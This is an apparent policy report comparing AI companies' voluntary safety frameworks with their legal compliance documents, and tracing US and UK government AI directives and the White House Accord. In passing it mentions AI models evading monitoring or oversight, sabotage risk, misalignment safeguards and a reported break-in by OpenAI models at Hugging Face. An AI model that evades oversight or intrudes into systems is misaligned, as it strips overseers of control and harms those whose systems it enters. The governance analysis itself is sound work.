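The collective-action argument applies most directly to the pause, and it depends on how rivals respond. Suppose Larkfield and its four rivals each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, which makes the total risk about 4.9%. If Larkfield pauses and cuts its own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 4.0% if the rivals' risks stay the same. The pause would increase the total risk only if each rival's risk rose from 1% to more than about 1.2%, which could happen if Larkfield's customers and researchers moved to them or if they sped up to use the opening.

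That could happen, but Anthropic published no estimate of how large the effect would be. The argument that one company adds little to the total risk isn't enough, because all five companies could make it and together they create all of the risk.

Anthropic's earlier exception had also dealt with much of the problem. Version 2 explicitly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was careless, although version 3.0 described the old policy as binding "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The collective-action argument justifies such an exception, but it does not by itself explain why the exception had to apply generally, even when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Karnofsky's point about the pressure on risk assessments explains that step better.

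The argument that the security standard is infeasible is weaker than it first appears, because RAND's judgement concerns SL5, whereas the standard that Anthropic moved to the industry column is roughly SL4. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could not protect its weights from state-backed attackers within two years unless it paused or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect was similar. That would make the standard very hard to meet, but not impossible. Collective action matters here because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

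Neither argument explains why Anthropic dropped the affirmative case under AI R&D-4. Crossing that threshold required level 3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument. By then the company was already writing sabotage risk reports on its most capable models, so the extra work would hardly have let a competitor overtake it. The pressure Karnofsky describes came from the higher thresholds, where declaring that a model had crossed one could have meant a pause. Anthropic found it hard to judge whether a model had crossed AI R&D-4, which is a reason to replace the threshold. But it could still have kept the duty to show that the risk was acceptable and applied it to every new leading model.

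Other changes have little to do with competitors. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy for dropping radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, that judgment looked weaker for cyber risks five months later, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The reasons given for the spring 2025 changes did not mention competition. Collective action problems also don't explain why Anthropic made so few new promises that it could keep alone. Williams and Freund proposed two that would not have required it to stop work: minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals, and a board vote before the release of models above a set level of ability.

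### A threshold met nine months later

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the remaining AI research threshold. According to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company made the disclosure in a securities filing and based it on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

This makes it possible to compare what the old and new policies would require. In May 2025, the nearest threshold was AI R&D-5. A model met it if Anthropic observed or projected two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year. Anthropic estimated that average as a 35-fold annual increase in effective training compute, which accounts for both more computing power and better methods. Two years at that rate would be a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

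The July 2026 version also requires a doubling in the rate of progress, but relative to both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. Automation must be a plausible cause of much of the increase. The two versions measure progress differently, so they can't be compared exactly, but the newer test looks at least as demanding. The expectations that met it would probably have met AI R&D-5 too.

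| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | At minimum, protection against theft by states | Ambitious research projects on security |
| Misaligned models | An affirmative case expected | Systematic assessments of the model's behaviour, with findings in a Risk Report |
| Misuse and insiders | Not yet specified | Internal attack testing that outperforms Anthropic's bug bounty, and AI monitoring of development logs |
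| Way out | Lower safeguards if a competitor is careless | None needed |

Some of the newer duties are substantial, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished the one on attack testing in October. But the requirement most likely to have slowed the company, security against attacks by states, became a recommendation less than nine months before it would probably have applied.

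The announcement also gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, when it could have waited for clearer results. A company that faced a pause would have had good reason to wait. An outside evaluation, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had already found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. One case cannot show whether Anthropic would have made the same declaration under the old policy. But a threshold is easier to declare met when less follows from it, so the new policy may have made Anthropic more candid by weakening the protection the threshold provided.

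### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI had revised its *Preparedness Framework* ten months before version 3.0. The 2023 version tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe, alongside weapons, hacking and autonomy. OpenAI had rated several models, including GPT-4o, as "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked a release. The 2025 version no longer tracks persuasion, which OpenAI said it would address through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Those measures may suit the problem better, but none sets a level of ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back.

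OpenAI also narrowed its testing. In 2023 it planned to test versions of each model fine-tuned, or trained further, for the specific kind of misuse being assessed. Under the 2025 framework it tests a version that rarely refuses requests, and fine-tuning is given as an example of what it might do if it plans to release the model's weights. Removing refusals exposes the capabilities a model already has, but fine-tuning can add new ones, and an attacker who stole the weights could fine-tune the model too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had left this change off its published list of changes.

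In other respects the framework improved. OpenAI set out criteria for deciding which risks to track, and it described separate safeguards against malicious users and against misaligned models. It later proved ambiguous when OpenAI had to apply the safeguards against misaligned models, but outsiders at least had a commitment to hold it to, even if the terms were disputed.

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This exception is stricter than the one in Anthropic's version 2, which a competitor could trigger just by being about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, which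 would limit how far two companies with this clause could lower their safeguards in response to each other.

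## Voluntary policies and the compliance documents beside them

Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten safety policies that no law had required them to write. Each company now has a separate document for its legal duties, which contains different commitments. A company can drop a risk from its voluntary policy but keep it in the legal document, or include a promise to stop work only in the voluntary policy, which regulators don't enforce. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its work, or between that work and its purpose.

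### Policies kept apart from the work

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures that do little for their work because governments, funders and professions expect them, and an organisation without them loses support. These structures often conflict with daily work or with each other, so managers keep them on paper, let staff work as they think best, and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan did not treat this as simple fraud, since the gap can let skilled people do good work while their employer satisfies incompatible demands.

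OpenAI's generous public promise of 20% of its computing power fits this account, because managers went on allocating chips through the usual quarterly budget.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell called this policy–practice decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). They argued that another form, means–ends decoupling, was becoming more common. In this form, an organisation carries out its policy, with real staff and reports, but the policy does little to achieve the intended outcome. They linked the change to growing demands for accountability, because outsiders can more easily check whether an organisation followed a procedure than whether the procedure helped. xAI ran its honesty benchmark and published the scores, but nobody could tell from the scores whether people would keep control of the model.

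An inspector who visits Larkfield, the invented AI company, can discover that it skipped a test. But if Larkfield ran every test, the inspector will find complete records and no violation, even if the tests can't detect a dangerous model.

Documents written to comply with safety law can also lose the goal of reducing risk. METR based its template framework mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, with additions from California's SB 53. It warned that it did not believe the text "reduces risks to acceptable levels", and that some of the sample safeguards might be too weak for the risks they are paired with. A developer could therefore follow the template fully and still release a dangerous model.

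### How employers shaped discrimination law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when a law leaves organisations to work out how to comply. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but barely specified what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel specialists recommended as protection against lawsuits. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger argued that courts then came to accept these procedures as evidence of compliance. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure.

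Edelman and colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time. They were most likely to defer when the worker had little power, or when the case depended on something about the employer that a judge could not observe directly. A judge also can't directly observe whether an AI company has reduced a catastrophic risk far enough.

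AI law is even more closely tied to company practice, because the companies wrote their frameworks first. Williams and Freund describe those frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic welcomed California's SB 53 for formalising "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow".

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators left out several provisions of SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed, including annual independent audits, the ability to shut a model down fully, and safety requirements that applied before training began. They also removed a draft provision that would have let the Attorney General make rules on the law's key definitions. If a court had to decide what counts as an adequate framework, the companies' own documents would be the obvious examples.

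No court has yet done this, and Edelman's theory does not depend on companies wanting weak laws. Anthropic has argued that Congress should not override state laws unless it creates a rigorous federal system, and has proposed testing for catastrophic risks and licensing evaluators. The baseline state standards that California recommended in November 2026 would also leave companies less room to define compliance themselves.

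### Which document the law covers

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with SB 53, two weeks before the law took effect. Anthropic named the new document as its framework under the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice.

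The two documents use "catastrophic" differently. In the voluntary policy, Anthropic applies the word to the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. In the compliance document, it addresses California's much lower threshold.

Anthropic did not stop assessing radiological, nuclear and cyber risks after it rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026. The compliance framework already covered them, and Anthropic (2026) still listed them there in July. An auditor who compared only the old and new versions of the voluntary policy would record them as omitted. The July list also includes harmful manipulation, which Anthropic's December summary did not mention. None of these risks has its own threshold in the voluntary policy.

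OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under SB 53. It is also the public summary of the fuller framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU's code. OpenAI (2026) described the older *Preparedness Framework* as "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the misalignment clause in the *Preparedness Framework*. A similar complaint about a model released now would have to start from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no such clause. The complainant could point out that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, and that it refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of its decision-making. Whether that makes the older promises enforceable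 is an open legal question.

### OpenAI's two documents compared

Bold type marks commitments that appear only in the voluntary text.

| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* (voluntary, April 2025) | *Frontier Governance Framework* (legal, May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with five more areas under research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
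| Thresholds | High and Critical, **with specific safeguards or actions listed for each** | Three tiers for most risks, with no list of safeguards for each tier |
| Duty to halt | **Halt further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards** | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Internal models | **Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cyberattacks** | Covered "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |
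| Outside review | **OpenAI will use outside testers if it decides a release warrants them and they are available** | OpenAI "may" consult outside experts |
| Changes | At OpenAI's discretion, with a list of key changes in the 2025 version | Reasons for material changes published within 30 days, and a review at least every 12 months |

The thresholds for cyberattacks are nearly identical. Tier 3 in the legal document repeats the wording of Critical, including the phrase "all severity levels", so a model that reaches one also reaches the other. But only the voluntary text requires OpenAI to halt development. The legal document allows OpenAI to approve "continued development and internal use" of a model whose remaining risk is acceptable. This could imply that development must otherwise stop, but the document explicitly commits OpenAI only to withholding deployment.

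OpenAI's voluntary policy has a measurable threshold for AI that improves itself. A model is Critical if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The legal document treats self-improvement as part of loss of control. It describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory except for self-improvement, but gives no separate tier for self-improvement. Its tiers instead describe how well a model works alone and how well it evades monitoring.

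OpenAI's clause on internal models is narrower than the corresponding requirement in SB 53. Under the law, developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and a model circumventing oversight is one example of that risk. OpenAI applies its processes to internal models "in some cases", and only for the risk in that example. If an employee used an unreleased model to design a biological weapon, the model would not have circumvented oversight. The clause would therefore not seem to cover the case, though OpenAI's security measures against insiders might.

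In other respects the legal document is stronger. The voluntary framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document also covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so only it would cover a cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage and killed nobody. However, its 50-death threshold leaves out serious injuries, which SB 53 counts. OpenAI introduces the threshold with "including", so it can still treat an attack that seriously injures 60 people as severe harm, but the text does not make this clear.

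The legal document also makes quiet changes harder. OpenAI must present material updates to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. If its reviews identify a failure to follow the framework, the EU's code also requires OpenAI to write and carry out a plan to fix it.

### Persuasion returns without a threshold

OpenAI's compliance document includes harmful manipulation as a risk category, a year after the company removed persuasion from its voluntary framework. OpenAI argued in 2025 that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society also had to respond but did not think this excused the company. The 2023 framework had set its Critical level for persuasion at a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against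 their own interests. Such a model seems capable of causing severe harm.

The EU's code probably explains the return. In METR's template, which follows the code, a developer always assesses four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's legal document has the same four.

The new category contains little that could hold back a release. OpenAI defines manipulation broadly enough to include election interference and influence operations, but calls its approach "exploratory". The document refers to a risk tier for manipulation without describing one. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but is still working out how to do so for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

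That last argument is reasonable. An influence operation depends on who runs it, how many accounts they have and whom they target, and a laboratory test of one model's arguments captures little of this. But monitoring after release can't stop a company from releasing a model that is too persuasive. A threshold could at least require closer monitoring or restricted access for a model that changed people's minds much more often than its predecessor. METR's template has at least one tier beyond current abilities for every risk a developer selects. OpenAI may have such a tier in the fuller EU document, but the public cannot check.

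The legal document lists manipulation as a risk again, but there is still no public threshold that would trigger a safeguard. Searching only for the word "manipulation" would therefore give the false impression that the document had repaired the loss from 2025.

### Protection for ambitious promises, or a way around the law

The best argument for two documents is that a company's lawyers will advise it to promise only what it is sure to deliver if it can face penalties for breaking any promise in its framework. A separate voluntary policy lets safety staff set targets they may miss. It also lets them revise a threshold when they learn that a test does not work, without first asking whether the change creates a legal problem.

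OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 supports this argument. The company paused some work on its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical capabilities "under our Preparedness Framework", so a document that no regulator enforces affected what it built and when. Meyer and Rowan's theory would describe that episode poorly.

A voluntary policy can also include outside checks. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. This partly replaces the annual audit that California left out of its law. The review covers procedure, not results, so it could detect policy–practice decoupling but not means–ends decoupling. Anthropic's Risk Reports, some of which go to outside reviewers, come closer to examining results.

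The argument against the split is that it lets companies choose which promises the law covers. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". About two months later, it dropped its promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic did this openly and gave reasons, but SB 53 did not require this, because the duty to justify changes applies to the compliance framework and the promise was in the voluntary policy.

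The law still places some limits on what companies can do under voluntary policies. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements made outside the compliance framework. A company that said it had halted development while secretly continuing could be liable, even if only its voluntary policy required the halt. If the company instead openly decided not to halt, it would not have made a false statement.

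Moving a promise into the legal document would not guarantee that a company would keep it, either. Larkfield's secure storage costs $9 million, and the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If the state counted the missing storage as one violation, Larkfield would save $8 million by paying the fine. The EU's much higher maximum fine gives a company a stronger reason to comply, but also to word its promises cautiously.

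Legal caution is a good reason for OpenAI to leave the self-improvement threshold out of its compliance document, since progress is difficult to measure and an honest company could misjudge it. It is a weaker reason to omit outside testing. The voluntary promise already applies only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and testers are available, so repeating it in the compliance document would add little risk.

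The duty to halt is the hardest commitment to make binding. OpenAI has reason to fear a binding version, because "halt" and "development" are undefined and a court might read them more strictly than the company does. But OpenAI could define the terms, for instance by promising to stop the largest training run for a Tier 3 model until its board committee had approved written safeguards. That promise would be narrower than the voluntary one, but California could enforce it. Leaving the whole duty in the voluntary text preserves the more ambitious wording but lets OpenAI withdraw the duty when stopping becomes most expensive.

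## From government AI strategies to agency tasks

A president or a legislature can order a government agency to complete a task and publish the result. These orders usually name who is responsible and often set a deadline, so outsiders can check whether they were carried out more easily than they can check a company's promises. But outsiders still need to find the evidence, and in the United States they often couldn't.

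### Forty-five instructions to federal agencies

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined how far US agencies had carried out one statute and two executive orders (a president's binding instructions to agencies), all from Donald Trump's first term.

- The AI leadership order of 2019 (Executive Order 13859) told agencies to promote AI research, share data and computing power, train workers and plan how they would regulate AI.
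- The trustworthy AI order of December 2020 (Executive Order 13960) set nine principles for the government's own use of AI, including that it be safe, secure and accountable. It also told agencies to publish lists of their AI uses.
- The AI in Government Act of 2020 called for a job category for AI specialists and for guidance on buying AI and reducing bias.

None of these laws was about catastrophic risk, but they show how well a large government turns general aims for AI into finished work.

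The researchers searched each text for instructions such as "shall publish" or "shall review" and found 45 that they could assess. They sorted instructions into those with a deadline, those with a definite product but no deadline, and those with neither. Between late October and mid-November 2022, they searched public documents for evidence that agencies had carried out each one. Where an instruction was ambiguous, they gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt.

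The table gives the results as whole-number counts that match the paper's percentages and add up to 45. The paper's text gives the number of implemented requirements as 11, but its percentages fit only 12, and the column headings in its summary table appear to be reversed.

| Law | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Could not be confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
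| Trustworthy AI order | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) |

The paper's headline finding is that fewer than 40% of the requirements could be verified. Agencies had demonstrably missed seven, but they may have completed some or all of the 26 that could not be confirmed. The true completion rate would be 84% if they had finished all 26 and 27% if they had finished none. The range is so wide because many instructions had no deadline or did not require anyone to publish anything.

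The statute did worst, even though Congress had passed it. Agencies met none of its four requirements with deadlines. The White House's budget office was supposed to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021, and other agencies were to publish plans for following it by April 2022. The budget office did not issue the guidance, so the other agencies had nothing to base their plans on. The government's personnel office also failed to create the job category or estimate how many AI specialists each agency needed.

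Many of the finished tasks were late. The leadership order set a deadline for the budget office to tell agencies how to approach regulating AI, and the office missed it by about 16 months. A report on computing power for researchers was also about 16 months late.

### Empty plans and missing inventories

The leadership order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for AI, and the budget office set a deadline of May 2021. Nobody had published a list of the agencies covered. Lawrence and her colleagues asked a member of the responsible committee and got no answer, so they drew up their own list of 41. By November 2022, only five of these had published a plan.

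The Department of Energy was one of the five, and it had written "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that gave it authority over AI, 10 barriers to using AI and four planned regulations or other actions. The two departments count equally in a tally of published plans. The Department of Transportation, whose agencies regulate aircraft and car safety, had published no plan.

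The share of agencies without an AI inventory depends heavily on which agencies are counted. Of 220 agencies that the trustworthy AI order might have covered, 168 (76%) had no inventory. But an agency that used no AI had nothing to list, and the order did not make clear whether it had to say so. Among 49 agencies that an earlier survey had found using AI, 23 (47%) had no inventory. The second figure is better evidence of failure because those agencies had something to disclose.

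Some published inventories were incomplete. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it uses on travellers, although it had already described the system on a public website and in six privacy assessments. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no AI uses, although the earlier survey had found some. By contrast, the government's ocean and weather agency listed 36 uses, mostly scientific.

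### Capacity, vagueness or priority

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of capacity, saying agencies had too few technical staff and too little committed leadership to plan for AI. They cite an estimate that in 2020, 60% of new machine learning PhDs went into industry and less than 2% into government.

They think vague instructions made the shortage worse. The orders left each agency to decide whether it was covered, which of its systems counted as AI, and whether a department should report for the smaller agencies inside it. An office with one overworked technology manager could easily spend weeks on those questions before listing any systems. The need for many approvals explains less here, because a single office could have done several of the missed tasks without anyone else's agreement.

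The researchers also consider whether agencies doubted that the orders would last. Trump signed the trustworthy AI order after losing the 2020 election, so officials could reasonably have expected the next president to drop it. That may explain some of the results for that order, but not the results for the statute, which stayed in force whoever was president and had the worst record of the three.

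The researchers released their findings in December 2022, and by the time of the 2023 paper at least eight agencies had published an inventory or an explanation. This suggests that priority mattered at least as much as skill, since those agencies are unlikely to have hired many machine-learning experts in a few months. More probably, someone senior noticed that the agency was on a list of those that had failed. Almost all of the agencies that responded belonged to a group over which the budget office has extra authority, which the researchers took as a sign that White House leadership matters.

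By then, Congress had written the inventories into law. A 2026 Brookings Institution study, summarised by the Digital Government Hub (2026), found that reported AI uses rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 at 41 agencies. Some of that rise must come from agencies using more AI rather than complying better. Still, about half of the relevant agencies had neglected the duty in 2022, and by 2025 it was producing a substantial public record.

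### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed a much broader order (Executive Order 14110) in October 2023. It required developers to report safety test results to the government for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure California later used in SB 53. Stanford researchers split the order into 150 requirements and tracked them. A year after the signing, the White House said agencies had completed on time every action due by then, more than 100 in all.

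The order and a later budget office memo also addressed the gap in leadership by requiring each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer and publish a plan for complying with the memo. An outsider who found an agency's inventory missing would then at least know whom to ask. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined compliance with both requirements at the largest agencies, using the budget office's template as a checklist for the plans.

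Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* (2025) lists the revocation as the first in a series of actions that also includes the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a December order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

An elected president withdrew the instructions publicly, on a known date, after telling voters he would, so an auditor should not record this as a failure of implementation.

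However, the repealed legal text contained many separate aims, and the government treated them differently after the repeal. The table shows what happened to five of them.

| Aim in the 2023 order | What happened to it | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the largest models report safety tests to the government | The Commerce Department had proposed a detailed rule but never finished it, and the government later relied on voluntary testing | Withdrawn openly |
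| The government tests advanced models | Testing continued under agreements with companies | Kept, with a stronger focus on national security |
| Agencies appoint AI officers and list their AI uses | The budget office replaced its memo in April 2025 and kept both duties | Kept |
| Suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences | A May 2025 order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise the screening rules, and the office missed the deadline | Postponed without an announced decision |
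| AI does not worsen discrimination | The Action Plan called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from federal guidance on AI risk | Withdrawn openly |

DNA screening is the clearest loss in the table. Trump's order kept the aim of preventing people from buying the ingredients of a biological weapon, and the Action Plan called for stronger screening. But the deadline passed without anyone announcing that the work mattered less, and voters are much less likely to notice a missed deadline than a repeal. The end of compulsory reporting had larger consequences for AI companies, but anyone could find out who had ended it and when.

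### Safety in the Action Plan

The Action Plan's main aim was to keep the United States dominant in AI. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan set out steps to speed up innovation by companies, build infrastructure and strengthen American leadership in AI policy and security. Safety appeared mostly as part of national security. The plan called for research into how models work and how to control them, and for the government to evaluate advanced models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also called for "secure-by-design" AI, which developers protect against attack from the start.

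Most of the plan's actions named a lead agency, but few had a deadline or a budget. Without a deadline, an agency that has done nothing after two years is not formally late. In the Larkfield example, this would be like assigning the task to the head of security without the 1 March deadline or the $9 million.

Government testing of models survived best, partly because an office already existed to do it. The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (May 2026) reported that CAISI had made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after their public release. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Action Plan.

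Someone who searched government documents for "AI Safety Institute" would therefore conclude that the work had ended, when it had expanded to more companies. But permission to test a model doesn't give the government power to block its release if the results are bad. The 2023 order hadn't included that power either, so it wasn't dropped from the order.

### A review framework that the public cannot read

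On 2 June 2026, Trump signed another order on advanced models. It asked officials to write a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to their most capable models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) discusses the order alongside the Action Plan's call for secure-by-design development.

According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, completing the last action the order required. They did not publish it. The government had begun the process after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had strong hacking abilities.

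Fortune (2026) reported that the framework defines which models are eligible and gives companies "up to 30 days" before public release to submit them. That wording could set a maximum lead time but no minimum. If Larkfield gave officials its model the afternoon before a morning launch, it might have met the timetable while leaving them one night to look for a biological weapons risk. The full text may rule this out, but the public can't check.

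The order says the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a company can refuse to take part without violating the order. The government did have a compulsory tool, export controls, which it had applied in June to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Center for American Progress says the controls forced the models out of public access. Companies might submit their models for fear of the same treatment, but that treatment depends on how officials feel about a particular company or model, and the public has no rule for predicting what officials will do.

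In September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking for the framework's release and arguing that the government should develop the review process openly. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, published the letter. Officials could have good reasons to keep some of the process secret. For example, publishing the exact tests for dangerous biological knowledge might help an attacker. It is harder to see why they need to hide the definition of an eligible model or the number of days a review takes.

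A tracker like the Stanford one would mark this requirement as implemented, probably on time. It could not show whether the framework gives officials enough time and information to find a dangerous model, which was the framework's purpose.

### What the White House Accord promised

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. His administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign the accord.

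The two-page text asks for four layers of protection, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
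3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law, but did not promise to support such a law.

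The structure is sensible, and it improves on many company frameworks in one respect, by calling for separate people to run a safeguard, check it, audit it and supervise the whole arrangement. A manager who wants to launch a product therefore has to persuade or mislead several others. But like the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, it imposed no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read its terms similarly.

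It also had no dates. Those came from a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and told companies to report incidents. On 3 December, it met the six signatories, and the White House published a timetable.

### Which promises got a date

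*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments with dates. The table compares them with the September promises.

| Promise in September | What the December announcement added | What still has no date or standard |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on dangerous abilities and alignment | A roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, and "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027 | What the standards must contain, and when the full controls must work |
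| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | The team must exist by 31 December | How quickly the company must fix a problem |
| An outside auditor who assesses the controls | The company must hire one by 31 December | When the audit must finish, what it must cover and who may read it |
| A board committee that supervises everyone else | The company "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January to review compliance | How often the committee meets afterwards |
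| Regular meetings between the companies on standards | Nothing in the timetable | When they meet and what they must produce |

This is real progress in turning an aim into a plan. In September a company could have done nothing for years without being late. About nine weeks later, each of the main promises had at least one deadline. Most of the deadlines were less than a month away, so companies had little time to wait for the public to lose interest.

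However, the deadlines cover the easiest part of each promise. A company meets the auditor deadline by signing a contract, but the accord asked for an independent judgement on whether the controls work. A company could meet the deadline with an auditor who never reports. Hiring has to come first, so this isn't yet a substitution of hiring for auditing. It becomes one if the companies and the White House treat the hiring as the result and never set a date for the audit.

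The timetable could also leave the board committee with very little to review. Suppose Larkfield had signed the accord, hired an auditor on 30 December, held its board committee meeting on 20 January, and adopted its minimum standards on 31 January. It would have met every deadline, but the committee would have reviewed compliance without an audit report and possibly without standards to compare the controls with. A second meeting after the audit would solve this, and the companies could commit to one now with almost no effort.

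The word "aim" weakens the committee's deadline further. In the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor, and they "committed" to having minimum standards, but they said only that they "will aim" to hold the board meeting. A company that tried to hold the meeting and failed would still have done what it said.

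The standards matter most because the auditor checks each company against them. "Minimum internal standards" seems to mean that each company writes its own. One company might require a person to approve every request a model makes to an outside computer, while another only logs the requests and reads a sample each week. Both could pass their audits. The regular meetings on shared standards promised in September could have fixed this, but that was the only promise without a date.

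The December statement also described the controls less fully than the accord did. The part that The Jerusalem Post quotes mentions alignment in "critical areas" and unexpected access to computer systems, but not the biological and chemical threats that the accord also named. Short statements omit details for many ordinary reasons, and the companies have not withdrawn any part of the accord. Their roadmaps, due on 31 December, will be better evidence. If a roadmap has no controls for biological risk, an auditor can record the omission.

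### Britain's promise of binding rules

The British Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto went further than any of the American measures by promising binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It did not specify what the companies would have to do or by when.

Within two weeks of winning the election, Labour set out its planned laws in the King's Speech, which opens a session of Parliament. On AI, it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and named no bill. In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, described a bill that would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the government's AI Safety Institute into an independent body. By mid-2025, ministers were instead planning a broader bill for a later session, which would also cover the use of copyrighted work to train AI. They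 had introduced neither version by the end of that year.

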